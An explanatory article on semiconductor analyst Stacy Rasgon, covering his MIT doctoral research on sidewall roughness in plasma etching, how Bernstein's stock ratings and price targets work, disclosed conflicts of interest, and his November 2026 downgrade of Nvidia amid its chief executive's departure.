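# Stacy Rasgon's career from engineering research to semiconductor analyst at Bernstein

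## Rasgon's path to Bernstein and what a sell-side analyst does

Stacy Rasgon is the senior analyst for US semiconductors and semiconductor capital equipment (the machines that make chips) at Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm. He is a sell-side analyst, meaning he works for a brokerage and publishes forecasts and stock ratings for its investor clients. Those clients, mostly fund managers, are called the buy side. Rasgon joined Bernstein in April 2008 after working as a management consultant. Before consulting, he was a chemical engineer who studied how chips come out of the etching process.

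The companies he follows include Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Much of the AI industry depends on them. Intel makes processors for PCs and servers and, unlike the other two, runs its own chip factories. These companies' results can move share prices well outside the chip industry, so reporters want an informed outsider to interpret them. Rasgon suits that role because fund managers have voted him the top analyst in his field and he is willing to criticise the companies he covers. The chip industry also seeks him out, and in January 2025 he joined analysts from Citigroup and TD Cowen on a "Bulls and Bears" panel at the strategy symposium of the trade association SEMI (2025).

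### From engineering to Wall Street

Rasgon earned a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering, summa cum laude, from the University of California, Los Angeles, according to SEMI's speaker biography, *Stacy Rasgon, PhD, Bernstein Research*. He then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a doctorate in the same subject. During his studies he worked as a co-op engineer, alternating coursework with paid jobs in industry. Institutional Investor's *The 2015 All-America Research Team* (2015), the magazine's yearly ranking of US analysts by buy-side votes, lists two such jobs, one at Spectrolab, a California maker of solar cells for spacecraft, and one at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York. The dates of these jobs come only from a career directory, The Org's *Stacy Rasgon*, which has him at Spectrolab in 1997 and at IBM in 2002.

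At IBM he studied line edge roughness, the nanometre-scale unevenness along the edges and side walls of a chip's features. He looked at how it forms during plasma etching, in which an electrically charged gas carves those features by removing material from a wafer. His doctoral thesis, *Origin, Evolution, and Control of Sidewall Line Edge Roughness Transfer* (Rasgon, 2004), dealt with the same problem. He submitted it on 21 October 2004, and Herbert Sawin, a professor of chemical and electrical engineering, supervised it. MIT's library dates the thesis to 2005, the year of the degree, so both years appear in accounts of his career. He also holds a certificate in financial technology from MIT's Sloan School of Management.

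After MIT, he joined the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, where The Org lists him from 2005 to 2008. He became an engagement manager, running a consulting team day to day, and Institutional Investor reported that he worked primarily for semiconductor companies. According to SEMI, he advised clients across the chip supply chain and three continents about strategy, operations, and mergers and acquisitions. The Org also lists procurement and pricing.

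His consulting work was similar to his later job. A consultant who helps a chipmaker set prices or weigh a takeover has to work out what the company earns on each product and what its rivals are likely to do. An analyst tries to answer the same questions from outside the company, mostly using published figures. Neither SEMI nor Institutional Investor gives Rasgon's reasons for leaving research or consulting. He joined Bernstein in April 2008, about five months before Lehman Brothers failed, and has covered US chip stocks there ever since.

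### From a forecast to a rating

An analyst starts work on a company with a model, usually a spreadsheet that projects the company's income several years ahead. For a chip company, the first lines are sales in each market, such as data centres or PCs, calculated as the number of chips sold times their average price. The analyst subtracts the cost of making the chips, then spending on research and overheads, then tax, and divides what remains by the number of shares to get earnings per share. Analysts disagree mostly about the sales lines. Chip demand swings widely, and profits swing even more because a chipmaker can't easily cut its engineering budget when orders fall.

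The analyst then chooses a multiple, the number of dollars investors will pay for each dollar of yearly earnings. Multiples tend to be high for fast-growing companies and low for companies whose profits look temporary. Analysts usually start from the multiples at which the stock and its competitors have traded before, but the choice takes judgement. Multiplying earnings per share by the multiple gives the price target, the share price the analyst's valuation supports, usually about a year ahead.

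A hypothetical chip company has forecast sales of $20 billion. Making the chips costs $8 billion, and research and overheads cost another $5 billion, which leaves $7 billion before tax. Tax at 15% is $1.05 billion, so the company earns $5.95 billion, or $5.00 a share across 1.19 billion shares. An analyst who thinks the stock should trade at 30 times earnings sets a price target of $150. If the shares trade at $120, the implied return is 150/120 − 1, or 25%.

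Whether 25% is good enough depends on the rest of the market. Bernstein rates stocks against an index, which for shares on US and Canadian exchanges is the S&P 500. Bernstein's *Required Regulatory Disclosures*, as they stood in April 2022, define three ratings:

- Outperform: the stock will beat the index by more than 15 percentage points in the year ahead.
- Market-Perform: the stock will finish within 15 points of the index, above or below.
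- Underperform: the stock will trail the index by more than 15 points.

Bernstein counts these as buy, hold and sell for regulatory purposes. It can also mark a stock Not Rated while it suspends its view.

Suppose the analyst expects the S&P 500 to return 8%. The invented company's expected return is 17 points higher, so the analyst rates it Outperform. The table shows the same stock, still at $120, as the analyst changes the two inputs.

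| Case | Earnings per share | Multiple | Price target | Implied return | Against an 8% market | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $5.00 | 30 | $150.00 | +25.0% | +17.0 points | Outperform |
| Earnings cut by a tenth | $4.50 | 30 | $135.00 | +12.5% | +4.5 points | Market-Perform |
| Lower multiple | $5.00 | 25 | $125.00 | +4.2% | −3.8 points | Market-Perform |
| Both changes | $4.50 | 25 | $112.50 | −6.3% | −14.3 points | Market-Perform |

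Two fairly modest changes lower the target by a quarter, but the rating drops only to Market-Perform, the middle rating, because that band is 30 points wide. A reader who sees only the rating can miss a large change in the analyst's view.

A correct relative rating also doesn't guarantee a profit. If the S&P 500 fell by 30% and the stock by 10%, an Outperform would have been correct, but the stock's owners would still have lost money. Other firms rate stocks differently. Under the *Equity Research Ratings System* (2024) of the Swiss bank UBS, analysts forecast a stock's own return over twelve months, including dividends, and then compare it with bands that UBS sets relative to a standard estimate of the market's return.

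In practice, Bernstein's ratings and price targets don't always match as the definitions imply. *Sanford C. Bernstein Stock Recommendations and Price Targets*, an online tracker, lists entries for AMD and Intel dated 17 June 2026. AMD was rated Outperform with a target of $600 and a share price of $533, an implied gain of about 13%. Intel was rated Market-Perform with a target of $100 and a share price of $133, an implied loss of about 25%. Under the 2022 margins, both ratings would fit their targets only if Bernstein expected the S&P 500 to fall by about 10% or more. The likelier explanation is that a share price can rise above a target before the analyst revises it, and that analysts change ratings much less readily than targets. Bernstein may also have changed its margins since 2022.

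Analysts revise their estimates continually. US companies report results every quarter, usually with a forecast for the next one. The analyst compares both with the model, updates the estimates and publishes a note, often overnight, then takes calls from clients who want to know what changed. Analysts also change their views between reports. Rasgon, who was covering eight US chip companies at the time, told Institutional Investor that he had begun 2015 "reasonably positive" on his sector but had become more cautious in June. He said weakness in PCs and communications had deepened and seemed to be spreading to smartphones and possibly to industrial customers.

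Many clients have little use for the rating. A fund manager with a research staff may want the analyst's model, or an hour with someone who knows why a new manufacturing process is late. In the 2015 profile, one investor particularly praised Rasgon's research into how the whole industry works.

### Who owns Bernstein and who pays it

Bernstein dates its founding to 1967 and later opened offices in Britain, Hong Kong, Singapore and India. The asset manager AllianceBernstein bought the business in October 2000, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. AllianceBernstein's parent is the insurance group Equitable Holdings. For most of Rasgon's time at Bernstein, the firm's research arm has belonged to an asset manager, while many competitors' research arms belong to investment banks.

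Bernstein's ownership has since changed. In November 2022 AllianceBernstein and the French bank Société Générale announced that they would combine their share-trading and share-research businesses, and in April 2024 AllianceBernstein (2024) announced the launch of the joint venture under the Bernstein name. Robert van Brugge, who had run Bernstein's research business since 2011, became the venture's chief executive (Société Générale, 2024). The partners set up two legal entities, one in New York for North America and one in London for Europe and Asia. The aim was for Société Générale to own both outright after five years, according to Che (2024), in *SocGen and AllianceBernstein Start Bernstein Equities JV*. In January 2026 the partners merged the two entities and AllianceBernstein kept 49%, according to Medici List's *AllianceBernstein LP*, a summary of the company's annual filing. That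 would leave Société Générale with the majority.

Bernstein's clients pay for research either directly or through commissions on the trades they place with the firm. Medici List's *AllianceBernstein Holding LP* reports that the business brought in $386.1 million in 2023 and $96.2 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is almost exactly a quarter of the 2023 one because it covers only January through March, after which the business left AllianceBernstein's books.

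Analysts' pay depends on what Bernstein calls "account penetration, productivity and proactivity of investment ideas". Account penetration presumably means how many client firms use an analyst's work, and how much they use it. Bernstein said in the same disclosures that it does not pay analysts for helping to generate investment banking revenue.

### Conflicts of interest

That statement addresses the best-known conflict of interest in sell-side research. An investment bank earns fees when companies sell shares or buy one another, and a company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst tells investors to sell its stock. In April 2022 Bernstein had little of this business. It reported no banking clients among the 604 ratings it counted over the previous twelve months. It disclosed helping to manage one public offering in that time, for Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank.

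It disclosed several other kinds of conflict:

- Bernstein and its affiliates managed accounts that held more than 1% of the shares of some companies it rated, among them the chipmakers Qualcomm, Analog Devices and NXP. Nvidia, AMD and Intel were not on the list.
- Some of the companies it rated were also its clients for services other than banking. Microsoft was one.
- Some of its staff had personal ties to companies in the news. The brother of its global head of research had become chief executive of Western Union, and an associate was seeking a job at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.
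- Some analysts had investments of their own to declare. Rasgon held various cryptocurrencies.

Rasgon's entry is somewhat relevant to his work. In early 2022 people still used GPUs to mine Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, so its price affected demand for Nvidia and AMD chips. The link was indirect, and Bernstein did not disclose the size of his holdings.

Analysts also face pressures that never appear in a disclosure. They want access to executives, who can be slow to return a critic's calls, and many of their clients already own the stocks and would rather not see a downgrade. The spread of Bernstein's ratings is consistent with these pressures but doesn't prove that they affected the ratings. In April 2022 the firm rated 55.5% of its stocks Outperform, 37.3% Market-Perform and only 7.3% Underperform. It would be remarkable if more than half of so many stocks beat their benchmarks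 by over 15 points in a year. Some of the tilt may be innocent, since analysts have some choice over which companies to cover and may prefer those they like. Either way, Underperform ratings were rare at Bernstein, and Intel had carried one since July 2020. Investors also valued Rasgon's readiness to offend executives. One told Institutional Investor that he was among the few analysts who "call out management teams for excessive pay packages".

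The joint venture increases Bernstein's exposure to the banking conflict. Société Générale can now offer its clients everything from research and trading to help with issuing new shares, according to TipRanks' *AllianceBernstein, Societe Generale launch Bernstein joint venture*. Reuters' *SocGen, AllianceBernstein launch their cash equities JV* (2024) reported that the bank hoped the venture would win it more clients, notably for initial public offerings. That gives the bank a reason to care how its analysts rate companies that might hire it. The effect on Rasgon's coverage is probably small, since Nvidia, AMD and Intel went public decades ago. But large chip companies still sell shares and bonds and make acquisitions, and banks compete for that work.

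## His doctoral research on roughness in chip manufacturing

Rasgon studied line edge roughness for his doctorate. It was a growing concern in the early 2000s because manufacturers were preparing to make features less than 100 nanometres wide, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. He traced how the roughness passed from one layer of material to the next, tested ways to reduce it and worked on a machine for studying its causes.

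### How manufacturers make a chip feature

Manufacturers build a chip by adding thin films to a silicon wafer and carving a pattern into each one. A typical feature takes five steps:

1. The manufacturer coats the wafer with the material that will form the feature. This may be silicon oxide, an insulator, or polysilicon, which consists of many small silicon crystals. Polysilicon was then the usual material for a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off.
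2. A second film goes on top. It is either an anti-reflective coating, which keeps light from bouncing back, or a hardmask, which resists etching.
3. The manufacturer adds a light-sensitive polymer called photoresist, or resist for short, and shines light on it through a patterned mask. A liquid developer then dissolves some of the resist and leaves the rest standing as lines.
4. A plasma etch cuts through the second film wherever no resist covers it.
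5. Another plasma etch, usually with a different gas, carries the pattern down into the oxide or polysilicon.

In a plasma etcher, an electric current runs through a low-pressure gas and breaks up its molecules. This produces reactive neutral particles, which attack the surface chemically, and ions, which an electric field drives down onto the wafer. The ions speed up the reaction where they land, so the etch cuts mostly downwards. Some ions also strike the side walls at shallow angles.

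Yin's *Etching Kinetics and Surface Roughening of Polysilicon and Dielectric Materials* (2007), a later thesis from the same MIT laboratory, describes several problems caused by rough walls. A rough gate varies in width, which changes how far current has to travel through the transistor, and the roughness can scatter electrons and slow them. In the chip's wiring, rough walls can leave gaps in protective linings or let neighbouring wires touch and short-circuit.

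Small features make all this worse because the roughness doesn't shrink along with them, as Kawai, Guo and colleagues at MIT later pointed out. At IBM, Mahorowala, Goldfarb and colleagues (2002) had already warned in *Transfer of Resist Roughness into Substrates during Plasma Etching* that for features below 150 nm, roughness from the resist alone could use up the whole permitted error in a line's width.

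Engineers usually measure roughness as a root-mean-square (RMS) value. They record the height of the surface at many points, then calculate how far those heights typically lie from the average:

RMS = √[ Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / n ]

Here zᵢ is the height at each point, z̄ is the average height and n is the number of points. Suppose four points on a wall have heights of 3, 9, 11 and 17 nm. The average is 10 nm, and the heights differ from it by −7, −1, 1 and 7 nm. The squares of these differences add up to 100. Dividing by four gives 25, and taking the square root gives an RMS roughness of 5 nm. Squaring gives large differences more weight than small ones.

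### Following the roughness down the wall

Most earlier researchers had photographed resist lines from above with an electron microscope before etching. Those images couldn't show what etching did to the walls, and the etched wall is the part that affects the finished chip.

To examine the walls directly, Rasgon broke samples parallel to the lines, turned each piece 90 degrees and scanned the exposed wall with an atomic force microscope, which drags a very fine tip across a surface to map its height. One scan could cover the resist, the film beneath it and the oxide, so he could measure roughness at every depth. *Depth Dependent Spatial Frequency Analysis of Post-Etch Sidewall Roughness* (Rasgon, Sawin and colleagues, 2003), a talk with four IBM co-authors, credited the method to Reynolds and Taylor, who had published it in 1999. The tip can be too wide to reach the bottom of a narrow groove,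 in which case the scan may underestimate the roughness.

Rasgon measured an initial roughness of 3 to 5 nm RMS on resist made for 248 nm light. If a line's two edges vary independently, its width typically varies by √2 times the roughness of one edge, or about 4 to 7 nm. That would be 4% to 7% of the width of a 100 nm line, and twice that share of a 50 nm line.

At this stage the bumps had no particular direction, and the wall was about equally rough from top to bottom. The first etch, through the anti-reflective coating or hardmask, changed their shape as ions struck the wall and cut long grooves, called striations, down it. During the next etch these grooves acted as a template, and the same pattern appeared in the oxide below.

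Rasgon compared several combinations of materials. They were all about equally rough after the first etch, and differences appeared only in the oxide. With 248 nm resists and an aggressive oxide etch, hardmasks and silicon-containing coatings let more roughness through than organic coatings did. He suggested that the cause might be the films' composition or the gas he had used to open them, but didn't determine which.

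Resists for 193 nm light could print finer patterns but wore away faster in the plasma, so Rasgon had to use a gentler oxide etch, with higher pressure and less ion bombardment. The oxide came out about as smooth as it had with 248 nm resist and an organic coating. This comparison is weak evidence about the resists themselves, because both the resist and the etch changed. But it showed that a manufacturer could tolerate a rough resist as long as the roughness didn't transfer to the oxide.

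Rasgon therefore tried a more chemical version of the first etch, which relied more on reactions and less on the force of the ions. This made the grooves shallower and the oxide wall smoother. The largest improvement came on the hardmask samples, where roughness at the boundary between hardmask and oxide fell by almost 60%, from 8 nm to 3.3 nm.

Some etching gases leave a carbon-rich polymer on the surface while they etch. When Rasgon etched polysilicon gates, this polymer filled dents in the wall during the hardmask step, making the gates smoother but also wider than intended. Gate width is one of the dimensions manufacturers control most tightly, because a wider gate gives a slower transistor. An engineer who wanted smoother gates had to decide how much extra width to accept, or start with a narrower line to make room for the polymer.

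IBM researchers were closely involved in this work. Mahorowala, Goldfarb and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of thin resist processes on post-etch LER*, used the same microscope method and demonstrated ways to get a smooth result even from thin resist. Rasgon is ninth of the 21 authors. He was also a co-author, with his supervisor Herbert Sawin, of a 2004 journal paper led by IBM's Dario Goldfarb. Yin reproduces its images, in which a wall with no grooves before etching becomes striated in the first etch and more deeply striated after 45 seconds of oxide etching. IBM's group had begun studying the problem before Rasgon's name appeared on its papers, so the findings belong to a joint programme as well as to his thesis. (MIT's catalogue entry for Rasgon's thesis misspells Sawin's name as "Swain".)

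Later work in Sawin's laboratory supported the main finding. In a 2008 thesis, *3-dimensional modeling and simulation of surface and sidewall roughening during plasma etching*, Kawai simulated polysilicon etching in chlorine and concluded that side walls became rough mainly because roughness passed down from the resist and anti-reflective coating. Kawai used a different method and gas from Rasgon, though Sawin supervised both projects.

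### Polymer on insulating films

Rasgon found that polymer could also roughen low-k films, insulators that manufacturers put between a chip's wires to reduce signal delay. Some of these films contain tiny pores because empty space insulates better than solid material.

Manufacturers often etch these films with fluorocarbon gases, which deposit polymer as they etch. Under some conditions the polymer collects in patches. Each patch acts as a tiny mask, shielding the film beneath it while the bare film around it keeps etching. This process, called micromasking, leaves the patches standing on small hills. Pores make micromasking worse. Yin, Rasgon and Sawin (2004) explained in *Low-k and Porous Low-k Sidewall Roughening* that polymer can lodge inside the pores, where the walls protect it from ions that would otherwise knock it away.

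Yin's thesis gives measurements from the work that followed, some of which Yin published with Rasgon and Sawin in 2006. The roughness of a porous film rose from 1.2 nm to 3.2 nm and then 9.0 nm during etching, while a solid film with similar chemistry stayed at about 1 nm under the same conditions. With half as much fluorocarbon in the gas, the porous film reached only 2.2 nm. Doubling the fluorocarbon kept the film smooth, but only because polymer built up over the whole surface and the etching stopped.

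Rasgon could reduce roughness in solid films by using a gas that formed less polymer or by adding oxygen, which limits polymer build-up, but porous films remained difficult.

### The plasma beam source

These experiments showed where roughness appeared but couldn't fully explain how ions cut the grooves. The plasma's chemistry, the ions' energy and the angle at which they hit all affect a side wall during etching. An ordinary etcher can't vary these independently. For example, changing the gas to test the chemistry may also change the ions.

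Rasgon's laboratory built a plasma beam source to separate them. In Yin's description, a copper coil powered a plasma in an upper chamber, and the choice of gas set the chemistry. A ceramic or quartz liner insulated the plasma from the chamber's metal walls, so the researchers could apply up to 500 volts to the plasma. This voltage accelerated ions out through a grounded metal grid and so controlled how hard they hit the sample. The ions then crossed a lower chamber that held so little gas that few collided with anything on the way. The sample sat in this chamber on a rotating stage, which set the angle at which the ions hit. A flat sample turned almost edge-on to the beam stood in for a side wall.

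Rasgon and Yin both describe building such a source as part of their doctoral work, and Yin thanks Rasgon for helping to set it up, so it was probably a shared project.

Rasgon used the source to compare two forms of silicon in a beam of hydrogen bromide, a gas used to etch transistor gates. Polysilicon has a rough surface because of boundaries between its crystals, while single-crystal silicon is smooth. He exposed both to the beam at various angles and ion energies. Rasgon, Yin and Sawin (2004) presented the work as *Quantitative Plasma Beam Investigation of Polysilicon Sidewall Roughening* at a conference that November, a few weeks after Rasgon submitted his thesis.

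The ions wore down the high points on the polysilicon, but at angles almost parallel to the surface, they also cut striations into it. The single-crystal silicon stayed smooth in every test. Rasgon attributed the striations to raised grains, which block the beam so that the surface just behind them receives fewer ions and etches more slowly. At very shallow angles, ions also bounce off the surface and strike elsewhere. Grooves can therefore develop from small bumps, which a smooth surface lacks.

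This fits what Rasgon had seen on real side walls, where roughness in the upper layers started grooves further down. But he called the experiment preliminary, and he tested only one gas, on flat samples. Yin later showed that the result doesn't hold for every plasma. In argon, which removes atoms by impact alone, smooth single-crystal silicon roughened from 0.2 nm to 4.0 nm when the beam hit it at 15 degrees to the surface. Yin accepted Rasgon's hydrogen bromide result and attributed the difference to chemistry. Scattered ions seem to matter less when chemical reactions do much of the etching. Existing bumps are one cause of striations, but in some plasmas the ions can produce striations on a smooth surface.

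### What became of the problem

Part of Rasgon's thesis addressed chipmakers' planned move from 193 nm to 157 nm light, which the industry was already abandoning. The move would have required very thin resists containing a lot of fluorine. Rasgon warned that too much fluorine makes a resist etch faster, especially at its edges. He thought the usual single layer of resist over an organic coating might fail for some layers of a chip, and manufacturers would need hardmasks or two-layer resists.

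By the time he submitted the thesis in October 2004, the industry had largely chosen another route. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* (2004) reported that industry leaders meeting that January had settled on immersion lithography, which still uses 193 nm light but adds a thin layer of water under the lens to print finer patterns. Trybula's *Status of 157-nm optical lithography* (2005) found that developers had seriously scaled back work on 157 nm lithography by mid-2004, but left open whether it might reach production.

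The main obstacle was the lenses rather than the resist. According to Hofman (2023), in *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*, a history published by the Dutch lithography company ASML, the new machines needed calcium fluoride lenses, which split the light far more than the designers could allow. ASML profited from the switch to immersion, having sold more than 1,100 immersion machines by 2023, but its account of which technology won agrees with reports from the time. Immersion let manufacturers keep using their existing 193 nm resists, so Rasgon's measurements on those resists stayed relevant even though his warnings about 157 nm no longer were.

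Roughness is still a problem. The most advanced chips are now made with extreme ultraviolet light, and *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) names line edge roughness as a basic limit on making transistors smaller. The paper studies how light releases electrons inside the resist, an earlier step than the one Rasgon studied.

Etching machines are a main product of Lam Research and Applied Materials, two US equipment makers that Rasgon later covered at Bernstein. Their customers have to choose gases, pressures and ion energies for each layer of a chip, as he did for his experiments.

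## The companies he covers and how his ratings changed

Rasgon covers companies that sell chips and companies that sell the machines used to make them. The chip companies include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Broadcom. Qualcomm mainly makes smartphone chips, while Broadcom makes networking chips and helps customers such as Google design custom AI chips. The best-known equipment companies he covers are Applied Materials and Lam Research.

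Rasgon has always covered a short list of companies, because an analyst has to keep a detailed model of each one. He covered seven in 2013 and 2014 and eight in 2015. News about one company often changes his forecasts for the others. If Intel cuts its factory budget, Applied Materials and Lam sell fewer machines, and if Google places an order with Broadcom, Nvidia may lose one.

### The chip sector from 2013 to 2015

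In 2013 Rasgon expected chip sales to grow about as fast as the economy, with large booms and slumps. In an industry like that, investors gain little by just holding shares. They have to buy in the slumps and sell in the booms, or pick companies that are taking sales from their rivals.

In 2014 he favoured Broadcom. The shares cost $40.28 and his target was $46, about 14% higher. In May 2015 a competitor, Avago, agreed to pay more than his target for Broadcom, offering $54.50 a share in cash or a similar value in stock. Avago then took Broadcom's name, so the Broadcom he covers today is a much larger company than the one he recommended.

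He turned cautious on the semiconductor industry in June 2015. That was reasonable, since worldwide sales were flat that year after growing about 10% in 2014.

### Intel and AMD

Rasgon was already sceptical of Intel in 2013. He rated it Underperform from July 2020, the month Intel disclosed that its next manufacturing process was running about a year late. By the end of 2022 the shares had lost roughly half their value, while the S&P 500 had risen.

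Intel's later recovery went further than he expected. By June 2026 he had moved his rating to Market-Perform, but the shares were trading a third above his target. A client who relied on his valuation would have had little reason to own Intel during the last part of the rise.

He rated AMD Market-Perform in January 2026, but by June the online tracker of Bernstein's ratings listed it as Outperform. Judging by his later remarks, he probably raised the rating because AMD was selling more GPUs and gaining market share. In November he discussed the company on Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon Downgrades Nvidia After Jensen Huang's Exit* (2026), a short summary of the episode, describes AMD's GPU sales as nearly tripling to a little over $40 billion. He regarded the growth at AMD and Broadcom as a real gain in market share.

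### Nvidia before the downgrade

In May 2023 Nvidia forecast $11 billion of revenue for the next quarter, when analysts had expected about $7 billion. Rasgon told clients that in more than 15 years as an analyst he had never seen a forecast like it. The shares rose 24% the next day.

He still rated Nvidia Outperform in early November 2026, with a target of $400. Only one of the 73 analysts who covered the company had a sell rating, according to MarketWatch's *Even Wall Street's lone Nvidia bear says forcing out CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

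### The November 2026 downgrade

Nvidia's share price had been falling since early October, partly because investors doubted that demand for AI could last.

On the evening of 11 November, Rasgon cut Nvidia from Outperform to Market-Perform and halved his price target to $200. dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft NVIDIA CORP auf 'Neutral'* (2026) also records the change. Huang resigned on 12 November. The 24/7 Wall St. headline places the downgrade after the resignation, but EconoTimes' *Bernstein halves Nvidia price target to $200 on succession doubts* (2026) reported the lower target early that day, while Huang was still chief executive, so Rasgon was acting on the risk that Huang would leave.

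EconoTimes, reporting on a CNBC interview, identified the speaker only as "Bernstein", but it was almost certainly Rasgon, since the downgrade was his. The speaker conceded that the decision was difficult because the shares were very cheap, demand was strong and the uncertainty about Huang was unlikely to make customers buy less. "People still want the parts," the speaker said.

The speaker worried about who would choose Nvidia's direction. Nvidia owed its position to decisions Huang had made ten years earlier, before the market for them was obvious, and the speaker couldn't name anyone who would make equivalent decisions for the next ten years. "Jensen is Nvidia," the speaker said, repeating a line Bernstein had written the previous Sunday.

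After the resignation, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and the board started looking for a permanent one inside and outside the company. Rasgon kept his rating and target. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *低估值难抵管理层变动风险！伯恩斯坦对英伟达(NVDA.US)维持观望立场 目标价200美元* (2026) describes his new note in detail. He thought Kress could keep the business running and wasn't especially worried about its near-term results. But he thought more news might come out of the investigations, and a new chief executive might not be able to replace Huang, who had set Nvidia's strategy and managed its relationships with customers, suppliers and staff. Rasgon hoped to recommend the stock again, but found it hard to tell investors to buy it yet.

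His forecasts were anything but gloomy. Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2027 covers most of calendar 2026.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Growth | Data-centre revenue | Adjusted earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $406.9 billion | 88% | $378.3 billion | $9.20 |
| 2028 | $690.3 billion | 70% | $657.8 billion | $15.80 |
| 2029 | $954.1 billion | 38% | $918.2 billion | $22.28 |

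The forecast for fiscal 2027 alone is larger than the entire chip industry's 2013 sales of about $300 billion. At that time, Rasgon expected the sector to grow no faster than the economy.

To get his target, he averaged the earnings forecasts for fiscal 2028 and 2029, which gives $19.04 a share, and applied a multiple of about 11 (closer to 10.5 for a target of $200). On the same earnings, his old target of $400 would have needed a multiple of 21. Unless he had also cut his earnings forecasts sharply, most of the reduction came from the multiple. He expected Nvidia to earn a lot but thought investors would pay much less for each dollar of earnings while they didn't know who would run the company.

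That also explains how a worry about the next decade could affect a one-year price target. Nvidia had already designed the products it would sell in 2027, and a poor choice by Huang's successor might take years to hurt sales, but the share price could react much sooner.

### China and the investigations

On Odd Lots, Rasgon said his other main reason for the downgrade was the open government investigations. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and officials were looking into whether Nvidia's chips had reached Chinese users through other countries.

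Direct sales to China were only about 8% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the 24/7 Wall St. summary. That share would be about $33 billion on Bernstein's fiscal 2027 forecast. Rasgon thought the smuggling risk lay mostly among Nvidia's customers in Taiwan and was harder to measure. Taiwanese companies assemble many of the world's AI servers, so a sale to Taiwan doesn't show where the chip will end up. If some of those servers went on to China, Chinese demand would account for more than 8% of Nvidia's revenue.

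Tristan Gerra, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, had a similar concern about data centres in Southeast Asia. In MarketWatch's *Has Nvidia flown too close to the sun?* (2026), Gerra said demand linked to China had historically been higher than Wall Street estimated. Gerra thought the government might close loopholes in the region or ban exports to China of Nvidia's H200 AI chip. A ban could force Nvidia to write off about $5 billion of inventory.

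US cloud companies wanted far more chips than Nvidia could supply, so Gerra thought their orders could make up for lost Asian sales through 2027. But if the Asian orders disappeared in a quarter when the big cloud companies had little left to spend, the loss would reduce Nvidia's revenue that quarter.

### How other analysts reacted

Others downgraded Nvidia before Rasgon did. The research firm Aletheia Capital moved from buy to hold on 9 November, according to Byerly's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Rating Cut to Hold at Aletheia Capital* (2026). Gerra followed on 11 November, hours before Rasgon, and chose the same new target. Two prominent analysts, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley and Dan Ives, stayed positive. Ives's view appeared in MarketWatch's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang dilemma is a test of the AI industry's dependence* (2026).

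| Analyst | Rating | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerra (Baird) | Cut to neutral | $500 | $200 |
| Rasgon (Bernstein) | Cut to Market-Perform | $400 | $200 |
| Ives | Kept at outperform | $300 | $225 |
| Moore (Morgan Stanley) | Kept at overweight | – | – |

Gerra was gloomier than Rasgon about the business. Shortages of components were delaying data centres planned for 2027, and Gerra thought demand might be weakening too. In that case, the largest cloud companies' AI spending might grow by 40% or less. Bernstein expected Nvidia's data-centre revenue to grow by 74% over roughly the same period. Both forecasts could be right only if Nvidia took a larger share of that spending or sold much more to other customers, but Rasgon himself thought AMD and Broadcom were gaining share. Broadcom had forecast data-centre revenue of $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, about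 17% and 25% of Bernstein's forecasts for Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the most closely matching years.

Ives assumed that the board would remove Huang but believed Nvidia could thrive anyway. This was his main disagreement with Rasgon, and the evidence available that month could hardly settle it. Good results would show that Nvidia could sell products planned under Huang, but they would be weak evidence that someone else could plan the next ones.

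Moore and Rasgon were closer in their views than in their ratings. Moore called Huang's leadership "crucial to the company's strategic direction" and dropped Nvidia as a top pick. The immediate reason was a Morgan Stanley rule about stocks that fall too far, as the shares had lost more than 25% since Moore chose them on 2 October. Even Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, the only analyst with a sell rating, thought forcing Huang out would be a mistake.

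### What happened next

Rasgon said on Odd Lots that Nvidia's next results had to be flawless. He expected investors to question Kress about keeping staff and about vendor financing, in which a supplier helps its customers pay for its products. Such financing can make demand look stronger than it is.

On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 7% above Bernstein's estimate of $108.4 billion. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, and its shares rose nearly 4% in late trading, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). The results supported Rasgon's view that the near-term business was sound.

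Both of his worries remained. During the earnings call, the board ruled out Huang's return (Duffy and Towfighi, 2026, *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return as CEO during earnings call*). On the same day, *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action* (Almazora, 2026) described an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Three days later, Reuters reported that SEC staff were examining possible accounting problems, but noted that many such investigations end without any action.

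The shares fell 14% that day to close at $125.53, according to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026). They had fallen in all seven trading sessions since the downgrade and were down 28% from their close on 11 November. Anyone who sold on Rasgon's advice avoided much of that loss.

But the advice came late. By 20 November the shares were more than 47% below their October peak, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026), which puts the peak at about $237. More than half of that fall had happened while Rasgon still rated the stock Outperform. His new target of $200 soon looked high as well, because it implied a 59% gain from the share price of $125.53, far more than a Market-Perform rating would normally suggest.

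## His analyst rankings and media appearances

Rasgon joined the All-America Research Team in 2012 and ranked first in its semiconductor category in 2015. Buy-side votes determine the rankings and stock returns don't count, so a late downgrade like the one on Nvidia doesn't directly lower an analyst's place.

### How the survey works

Two editors at Institutional Investor thought of the survey over drinks in 1972. That year the magazine listed 85 analysts in 26 industries and published pictures of them dressed as American football players. The list soon affected careers. In Institutional Investor's *All America Research Providers*, a research head at Bank of America said investment banks had been willing to spend more on analysts who ranked well. The survey is now called Extel.

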